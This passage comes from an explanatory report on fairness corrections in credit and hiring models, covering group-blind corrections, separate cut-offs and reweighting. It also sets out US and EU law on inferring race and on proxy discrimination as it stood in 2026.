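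The correction also achieved little. Under the ordinary model, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The constrained model raised this ratio to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-off scores for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with accuracy less than 1% lower.

### Why separate cut-offs lose the least accuracy

The advantage of separate cut-offs follows from a short proof. Let $p$ be a person's true probability of repaying, given both their features and their group. The accuracy of any approval rule is

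$$\text{accuracy} = P(Y=0) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Y}\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\big].$$

The first term comes from refusing everyone, which is correct for all the people who would default. Approving someone with an 80% chance of repaying then adds 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 expected correct decisions, and approving someone with a 30% chance subtracts 0.4.

Suppose parity requires the lender to approve 40 people in each group. The total is highest if the lender approves the 40 people with the highest $p$ in each group, as a separate cut-off for each group does. Any other choice of 40 people from each group replaces at least one applicant with someone less likely to repay. A group-blind rule with the same two approval rates can therefore match this accuracy only if it approves the same people.

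The proof covers demographic parity, whether exact or approximate, and equal false-positive rates. It does not directly cover equal opportunity. It also assumes that the lender knows $p$, but in practice, estimates of it can be poor for groups with little data.

Lipton and colleagues then compared the two approaches on five public datasets, setting the separate cut-offs to match the accuracy of the group-blind correction. The table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity.

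| Dataset | Protected attribute | Ordinary model | Group-blind correction | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Sex | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employees leaving | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customers leaving | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

The group-blind correction left the groups slightly further apart on the income and credit data. On the credit data, accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%. The method relies on an approximation, so some of these failures may be specific to this method and not to group-blind corrections in general.

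The two approaches are equivalent when the other features fully encode group membership. If a function $g(x)$ recovers the group from the features, any rule $f(x, G)$ can be rewritten as $f(x, g(x))$. A sufficiently flexible model can then apply a separate cut-off to each group without receiving the protected attribute. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the attribute openly. They add that these methods give developers an incentive to collect features that, like hair length, predict group membership but not the outcome.

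### Why the order within groups has to change

Separate cut-offs keep everyone in the same order within their group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) proves that a group-blind score generally cannot preserve that order if it satisfies exact demographic parity. For scores, this means that both groups have the same distribution. The proof requires that the original scores differ between groups and that no combination of features reveals anyone's group with certainty.

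The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the corrected scores kept the original order within both groups. Each corrected score would then correspond to a single original score within each group. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and the model treats people with the same features alike, so this correspondence would be the same in both groups. But if the corrected scores also had the same distribution in both groups, the original scores would too, and there would have been no gap to correct.

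Divol and Gaucher also show that the most accurate group-blind score of this kind depends on two things, the ordinary prediction and a measure of which group a person resembles:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{P(G=A \mid x)}{P(G=A)} - \frac{P(G=B \mid x)}{P(G=B)}.$$

The measure is positive for people whose features are more typical of group A and negative for those whose features are more typical of group B. Two people with the same predicted chance of repaying can receive different scores because one of them has features more typical of group B.

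A developer who wants only a partial correction can choose how to spread it. Generali Lince and colleagues compare two ways of penalising the remaining gap. One moves everyone's score part of the way, so many people bear a small change. The other leaves some scores untouched and fully corrects others, starting with those where correction reduces accuracy least. Both can leave the same gap, so the size of the gap doesn't show how the correction was spread.

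### Who gains from resembling a group

For yes-or-no decisions, the best group-blind correction for demographic parity has a similar form. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, write the rule as a cut-off that varies with a person's features:

$$\text{approve if } P(Y=1 \mid x) > c + \lambda\,\Delta(x),$$

where $c$ is the ordinary cut-off and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. For the car lender, whose North is 80% group A and South 20%, $\Delta$ is 1.2 in North and −1.2 in South. With $c = 50\%$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the cut-off is 56% in North and 44% in South. A member of group B in North with a 52% chance of repaying now gets refused, while a member of group A in South with a 46% chance gets a loan. Yang and colleagues call such people masked candidates, because their features point to the wrong group.

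Because of masked candidates, the correction can lower both groups' approval rates. Suppose 20 of the 60 people the lender approves in North have scores between 50% and 56%, and nobody in South has a score between 44% and 50%. The new cut-offs then remove 20 approvals in North and add none in South. If 16 of those 20 people belong to group A and 4 to group B, group A's approval rate falls from 54% to 38% and group B's from 36% to 32%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 6 without anyone gaining approval, which Mittelstadt and colleagues would call levelling down. With different scores, both rates could rise instead.

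Yang and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs never lower the disadvantaged group's rate. But the share of its approved members who repay falls or, at best, stays the same, because the newly approved people are less likely to repay than those already approved. Some will default and damage their credit records, so an extra approval is not always a benefit.

The number of people in the disadvantaged group who lose out depends on how well the proxy identifies the group's members. Suppose the lender wants to raise group B's approval rate by 3 points and lower group A's by 3. It does this by approving more people in South and reducing approvals in North by the same number.

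| Group B's share of South | Change needed in each district | Group B members who gain, per 100 | Group B members who lose, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.3 points | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 5 points | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 15 points | 9 | 6 |

The weaker the proxy, the more people the lender has to move in the wrong direction to achieve the same result. With a perfect proxy, no member of group B would lose, but the lender would in effect be deciding by group. A group-blind correction therefore avoids harming the people it is meant to help only to the extent that it reproduces the explicit treatment by group that it was designed to avoid.

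### How much fairness methods reorder people

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, measured reordering within groups for seven fairness methods on five datasets. They ranked people by an ordinary neural network's scores, applied each method and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

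A value of 1 means the order is unchanged and −1 means it is completely reversed. The table shows the values within the protected group for the four methods that change scores. Disparate Impact Remover adjusts the input features, Learning Fair Representations re-encodes the data to hide group membership, and Meta Fair Classifier trains a model for a chosen fairness measure.

| Dataset and protected group | Adversarial debiasing | Disparate Impact Remover | Meta Fair Classifier | Learning Fair Representations |
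|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dutch census, women | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Law school, non-white students | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.87 | 0.62 |
| Student grades, boys | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

If there are no ties, a value of 0.78 means that 11% of pairs swapped places. Among women in the Adult data, the ranking from Learning Fair Representations was essentially unrelated to the original. That method also came close to parity on Adult, but only because it predicted a high income for 0.5% of people, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary model.

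The other three methods in the study adjust decisions after training and leave the scores unchanged. One of them sets a separate cut-off for each group, so decisions still follow the order of scores within a group. But a method for equalized odds changes randomly chosen decisions within each group, so it can refuse someone with a very high score and approve someone with a low one.

Reordering is not always harmful. On Adult, adversarial debiasing raised AUC among women from 0.811 to 0.834, so the new order matched recorded incomes better than the old one. On COMPAS, it lowered AUC among African Americans slightly, from 0.814 to 0.809. Retraining a neural network from a different random start would also reorder some people, so the fairness method may not have caused all of the smaller changes. Goethals and colleagues allow scores to depend on the protected attribute, so their results are not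 specific to group-blind models.

The study proves that if past bias lowered everyone's score in a group without changing their order, separate cut-offs can reproduce any optimal fair decision. For example, if women earn 10% less than equally educated men, a cut-off 10% lower for women corrects this. Reordering people within a group makes sense when bias has changed their order. If employers had penalised only mothers, the scores would rank mothers too low among women, and a fair correction would have to move them up. The methods in the study reorder people without identifying any such bias.

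### Reweighting with the true groups

Reweighting can also shift errors onto a protected group when the developer knows exactly who belongs to it. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested a common method that makes group and outcome independent in the training data. Each example's weight is

$$w = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}.$$

In one simulation, a minority made up 20% of the population and 13.5% of its members had a disease, compared with 10% of the majority. The overall rate was 10.7%, so each sick member of the minority had a weight of 0.107/0.135 = 0.79, and each sick member of the majority 1.07. The model therefore learned to predict the disease less often in the minority, even though the disease was more common there.

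The minority's false negative rate, the share of sick people the model missed, rose 6.1 points, from 30.7% to 36.8%. That meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. When the group with more disease was instead the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2.0 points, because the overall disease rate was already close to the group's own. Across six types of model, the increase for the minority ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points.

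Reweighting shrank the gap in false negative rates between groups from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that improvement came from missing more sick people in the minority. This harm was not visible in the usual summary figures, because the gap narrowed and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Reweighting did help minorities with less disease than the majority, lowering their false negative rate by 11.2 points.

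The simulations used accurate outcome labels. With inaccurate labels, raising a group's predicted risk may correct an error, for example if the group's recorded disease rate is low only because its members have less access to screening. The models also received group membership as an input, and no other feature was related to it, so Ionescu and colleagues did not test a correction that works through proxies. They note that the effect may differ when a model has to rely on proxies.

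### Do these harms reach methods without group labels?

The same objection applies to methods that use proxy groups, as the lender's two districts illustrate. A developer without group labels cannot count the people who lose out.

The argument is weaker for methods such as DRO, ARL and JTT, which give more weight to a model's errors. They do not require parity, so the proofs above do not apply to them. Nothing in the hiring simulation would have led them to reward long hair either, because past hiring depended only on experience. A model that had learned this would make equally large errors for people with the same experience, whatever their hair length. For the same reason, these methods would probably have left the difference in hiring rates in place.

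Corrections that work through proxies can favour the members of a group who resemble its typical high-error cases. Suppose 70 of a lender's 100 applicants in group B have short credit histories and 30 have long ones. Giving more weight to people with short histories who repaid raises accuracy from 60% to 70% for the applicants with short histories and lowers it from 90% to 80% for the others. Group B's overall accuracy rises from 69% to 73%, so worst-group performance improves, but the lender makes three more mistakes among the members with long histories. Members of group A with short histories may also benefit.

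No published experiment appears to have tested whether error-based methods cause this kind of harm. Comparisons of ARL, JTT and similar methods report results for whole groups, or for combinations such as Black women, but don't track which members gained or lost. Researchers could easily test this on public data that include race and sex. They could compare each person's decision before and after reweighting, then check whether the members of the protected group who received worse decisions were those whose features resembled another group's. The effect on decisions may be small in some settings, since ARL changed few predictions on the Adult dataset in Wang and colleagues' rerun.

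### Legal limits and do-no-harm rules

The people who most need an alternative may not be able to use separate cut-offs. Yang and colleagues note that US credit law bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender, although a hospital may be able to justify using a patient's sex in a diagnosis. A lender without group labels may have to choose between an imperfect group-blind correction and none. In the example that opened this section, the correction took loans from 3 members of group B and gave loans to 12 others. The harm to those 3 is a serious objection, but leaving the gap in place would have harmed the other 12 by denying them loans.

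Some of the measured harms are also small. The five women whom the constrained admissions model newly rejected came from a test set of about 4,500 applicants, and most people whose decisions changed were near the cut-off. However, the correction was small because the features barely predicted gender. A larger correction through such weak proxies would have changed many more decisions, including more women's.

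Lipton and colleagues propose a do-no-harm constraint, under which every member of the disadvantaged group whom the ordinary model would approve must still be approved. A lender that sets a separate cut-off for each group can satisfy this by not raising the disadvantaged group's cut-off. A group-blind lender cannot tell whose approval to protect, but it could keep every existing approval and reach parity by raising South's approval rate from 30% to 60%. This would take 30 more loans, 24 to group B and 6 to group A. The lender would need the money for them, and if it had already been approving the applicants most likely to repay, the new borrowers would default more often than its existing ones.

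## What the law says about inferring groups and using proxies

Suppose the car lender wants to know whether its model treats Black applicants worse than white applicants, and to correct the model if it does. The lender could estimate each applicant's race with BISG and use the estimates only to test past decisions. It could also use them to train a new model that doesn't take them as input. Or it could use race, or a proxy such as district, to decide who gets a loan.

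US credit law generally forbids lenders from basing decisions on race. Regulators have long accepted inferred race for testing, and have used it themselves, but the law on using it in training is unsettled. In the European Union, data-protection law can stop a lender from even inferring anyone's ethnicity.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two theories of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means deciding by a protected attribute or by an intentional proxy for it. A bank that refuses applicants from South because most of them are Black engages in disparate treatment, even if race appears nowhere in its files.

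Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others without enough justification. Suppose the bank uses an applicant's district only because it helps predict repayment, and Black applicants get fewer loans as a result. Traditionally, the applicants would first have to show that using district caused the difference. The bank would then have to show that the practice served a real business need. The applicants could still win by identifying an alternative, such as using repayment history, that met the same need with less harm.

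Machine learning blurs this distinction because a model can learn to use district as a substitute for race without anyone intending it. Sharma notes that using such a model is arguably disparate treatment. But if the law requires intent, applicants can challenge the model only for its impact. Cases involving unintended proxies are therefore the most affected when a regulator stops recognising disparate impact.

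### What a lender may collect

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), limits lenders' questions about race but doesn't stop them from estimating it from names and addresses they already have. As Xin and colleagues explain, this is how inferred race became a practical tool in US lending. Mortgage lenders have less need to infer race because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to collect data on applicants' race.

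A car lender that uses the exception for testing its own compliance must tell applicants that answering is voluntary and must not use the answers in its lending decisions. Regulation B makes the results of such a self-test privileged, so regulators and opponents in court can't obtain them if the lender corrects any likely violation. But the privilege covers only tests that create information the lender could not have derived from its loan files. BISG uses names and addresses from those files, so the privilege probably doesn't cover a BISG audit, and the results could be used against the lender in a discrimination lawsuit.

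### The Ally case

In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally of charging Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers more than white borrowers for car loans. Ally bought the loans from dealers and allowed them to add a markup to the interest rate. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the agencies estimated it with BISG. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and $18 million in penalties without admitting the charges. The CFPB brought similar cases against other car lenders from 2014 to 2016.

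Critics, including Republicans in Congress, questioned whether estimates of race were reliable enough to support penalties on this scale. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data that gave the critics some support. Both found that BISG overstated racial gaps compared with those calculated from borrowers' self-reported race, although later studies found errors in both directions. The argument for BISG was that without estimates, the government would have had little chance of detecting small price differences across thousands of loans.

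Ally settled, so no court decided who was right. In 2018, Congress repealed a CFPB bulletin explaining how the agency applied ECOA to car lenders. Congress did not change the act itself, so the repeal did not settle whether inferred race can prove a violation.

### How lenders look for proxies

Lenders have had to devise their own tests for proxies. Black and colleagues (2026), cited by Sharma, found in interviews that lenders often combine a reviewer's judgement with improvised statistical checks for inputs that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". The results of those checks inform the green, yellow and red lists described earlier.

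However, according to Sharma, practitioners agree that using credit scores does not create a risk of disparate treatment, even though scores differ between groups. The decision to use a feature therefore depends on whether it has an accepted business purpose as well as how much it reveals about race, so two careful lenders could classify the same new feature differently.

To check for disparate impact, lenders compare approval rates between groups, then look for another model with a smaller gap. People also disagree about what the law requires here. Some argue that a lender may reject a fairer model if it is less accurate, because a less accurate model no longer meets the lender's business objective. Under that reading, whoever defines the objective has a lot of control over the result.

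### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The main result for lenders is the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. It removes the "effects test" (disparate impact), which had been part of Regulation B since 1977.

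WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* reports the CFPB's argument that ECOA's wording, unlike the wording of some other anti-discrimination laws, does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposed amendments, most of them opposed, and adopted the amendments unchanged.

Under the rule, a neutral criterion still counts as discrimination if a lender designs or applies it as a substitute for a protected attribute, intending to advantage or disadvantage people by that attribute. Because intent to advantage also counts, the rule could cover a lender whose fairness method uses district to help Black applicants.

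Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims. Car loans have no such second protection in federal law.

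Employment law has moved in the same direction. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that federal guidelines on hiring were unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had interpreted the Civil Rights Act to allow liability for unequal results alone, whatever the employer's likely intention. The Justice Department explains that, under the opinion, an employer could defend a practice by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person complaining would have to prove that the practice caused the unequal results and offer an alternative that works equally well for the employer.

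The opinion does not change the Civil Rights Act or end claims brought by private individuals or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Epstein Becker Green adds that it binds only the EEOC. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The 0.8 rule of thumb for selection ratios comes from those guidelines.

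### The states' reply

Fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Massachusetts, responded in September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It maintains that disparate impact remains part of federal and state civil rights law, because neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a statute. It also recommends that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new obligations, but warns companies that these states still intend to enforce the existing ones.

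New Jersey, which did not join the guidance, had already gone further. In December 2025, it adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact that covers home lending and employment. On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). According to the lawsuit, the rule lets someone challenging a lender rely on census data instead of data about the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is statistically meaningful. The lender must then prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

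The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. New Jersey's rule does not explicitly require this. But the same change to a model might reduce a lender's liability under state law and increase it under federal law. Both state and federal law give lenders a reason to document why each feature is in the model.

### Insurance rules that call for inferred race

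Some insurance regulators have moved towards testing for unequal effects, even as federal agencies have retreated from it. Colorado's 2021 law SB21-169 bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected attributes. Insurers seldom record race, so the state's regulator drafted a test that relies on estimates of race.

Under the 2023 draft for life insurers, a company would estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and compare approval rates using regression. If the rates for two groups differed by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, the company would have to look for the variables responsible. The threshold for prices would be a 5% difference in the premium per $1,000 of cover.

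Because the trigger is fixed, errors in the estimated gap can change whether an insurer has to investigate. An overstatement of 29%, as in Xin and colleagues' test, would turn a true gap of 4% into a measured gap of 5.2%, and the insurer would have to investigate even though the true gap was below the trigger. If errors instead shrank the gap to 64% of its true size, as random mixing alone did in that test, a true gap of 7% would be measured as 4.5%, and the insurer would not have to investigate further. Xin and colleagues still described Colorado's testing framework as a draft in 2026.

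New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, is guidance on existing law and sets no single statistical test. Under this guidance, insurers should check whether their use of AI or outside data disproportionately affects a protected group. If it does, they should look for a legitimate explanation and a less discriminatory alternative. Insurers can use the group data they have or infer membership by accepted statistical methods. They therefore have more freedom to choose a suitable method than under Colorado's draft, but results are harder to compare between insurers.

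### European limits on inferring ethnicity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data except under strict conditions. These categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. They do not include sex or age, so a European lender can compare its treatment of men and women under the ordinary data-protection rules, but comparing its treatment of ethnic groups is much harder.

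Papageorgiou (2024) argues in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* that estimating ethnicity does not avoid the prohibition. EU guidance treats information about a person as personal data even if it is false. An estimate that someone is probably of Turkish origin is therefore special-category data, whether or not it is right. Zhu and colleagues argued that inaccurate proxies protect privacy, but on this reading the GDPR would still apply to such proxies.

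The inputs to the estimate may count as special-category data too. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "revealing" broadly enough to include information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. A postcode is ordinary data when a lender uses it to send a letter, but could become sensitive when the lender uses it to infer ethnicity. (Papageorgiou cites *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam answers, for this interpretation. The clearer authority is a 2022 ruling that publishing the name of an official's spouse could reveal the official's sexual orientation.)

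Some legal scholars fear that this interpretation would make almost all data sensitive. They would limit it to cases where the organisation intends to make the inference, or where the inference is reliable. The first limit would not help the lender, because it intends to infer ethnicity. The second might exempt the inputs to a proxy that predicts ethnicity poorly. The law is less clear about estimates for a whole dataset, such as "30% of applicants belong to this group", because they may not relate to any identifiable person.

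### The AI Act's exception for bias

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception to the GDPR's prohibition on processing special-category data. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include credit-scoring systems, may process this data when it is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. A US company that sells a credit-scoring system in the EU has to follow the same rules.

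The exception covers both inferred and self-reported ethnicity, but a provider has to justify its choice between them. Papageorgiou compares the two on how intrusive they are, how well they work and whether it would be reasonable to demand the alternative.

Inferring people's ethnicity is in some ways more intrusive than asking for it, because it processes extra data, such as surnames, and takes away their control over how others classify them. But a leaked file of recorded ethnicity is easier to misuse than a file from which someone would still have to infer it. Good recorded data gives more accurate measurements, though if landlords discriminate by the ethnicity they perceive, an estimate based on names may capture the problem better than the applicant's own answer. Inference is also cheaper, so it can be unreasonable to demand that a company collect the data again. Papageorgiou argues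 that ethical objections should count as well as cost, and concludes that providers have to decide case by case.

On the most demanding reading of "strictly", a provider may process sensitive data only if it is impossible to detect and correct the bias without them. Methods such as DRO and ARL would then become relevant, although they do not replace the detection that the exception is meant to allow.

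In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception beyond high-risk systems and letting companies that use AI systems rely on it, as well as those that develop them. It also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". Papageorgiou analysed the 2024 text, so a company relying on the exception needs to check the wording in force. In either version, the exception covers only the processing of data. Equality law determines whether a lender may then approve people at different rates because of their ethnicity.

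### Is a correction itself discrimination?

The first argument against corrections is that they harm some people, such as applicants in North who are refused loans because of their district's racial make-up. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal outcomes acts as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" and so pushes employers to make similar decisions. In July 2025, the US Attorney General issued guidance to recipients of federal funds that treats neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation chooses them as substitutes for race. One example in the guidance is recruiting in particular areas because of their racial composition.

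*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) supports part of this argument. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that it does not require equal results. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, stresses that the law forbids only unjustified differences and protects people of every race. She gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work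 successfully. Dropping a test like that corrects a disparity without favouring anyone by sex. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the Office of Legal Counsel mischaracterises what a claimant has to prove, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

*Ricci* also contains an argument for corrections. The Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all races when it designs a test, before anyone takes it. Choosing a model before anyone applies for a loan looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, because the lender isn't taking away an approval that an applicant has already earned.

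Courts have also accepted some neutral criteria that an institution adopted partly to change its racial mix. In 2020, a selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a process that reserved places for the best students at each local middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. Some parents argued that the new criteria were proxies for race, but a federal appeals court upheld the criteria in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court was applying the Constitution to a public school, so its ruling does not settle what ECOA allows private lenders to do.

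These arguments affect some corrections more than others. The lender's safest option is to remove a feature that predicts race but doesn't help predict repayment, because it could defend this change on accuracy alone. Choosing the model with the smallest racial gap from several equally accurate ones is easier to challenge because race influenced the choice, even though the chosen model treats people with the same features alike. Raising South's approval rate because most of its residents are Black is the riskiest, since the lender is then intentionally using district as a proxy for race. Lipton and colleagues would see little difference between this and using race openly.

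ECOA allows some open preferences through special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can set up for disadvantaged groups. But the CFPB's 2026 rule prohibits or restricts programmes that select people by characteristics such as race or sex, according to Steptoe. The federal housing department is also investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand home ownership among households of color. In November 2026, California joined other states in a letter to the bank opposing that investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).
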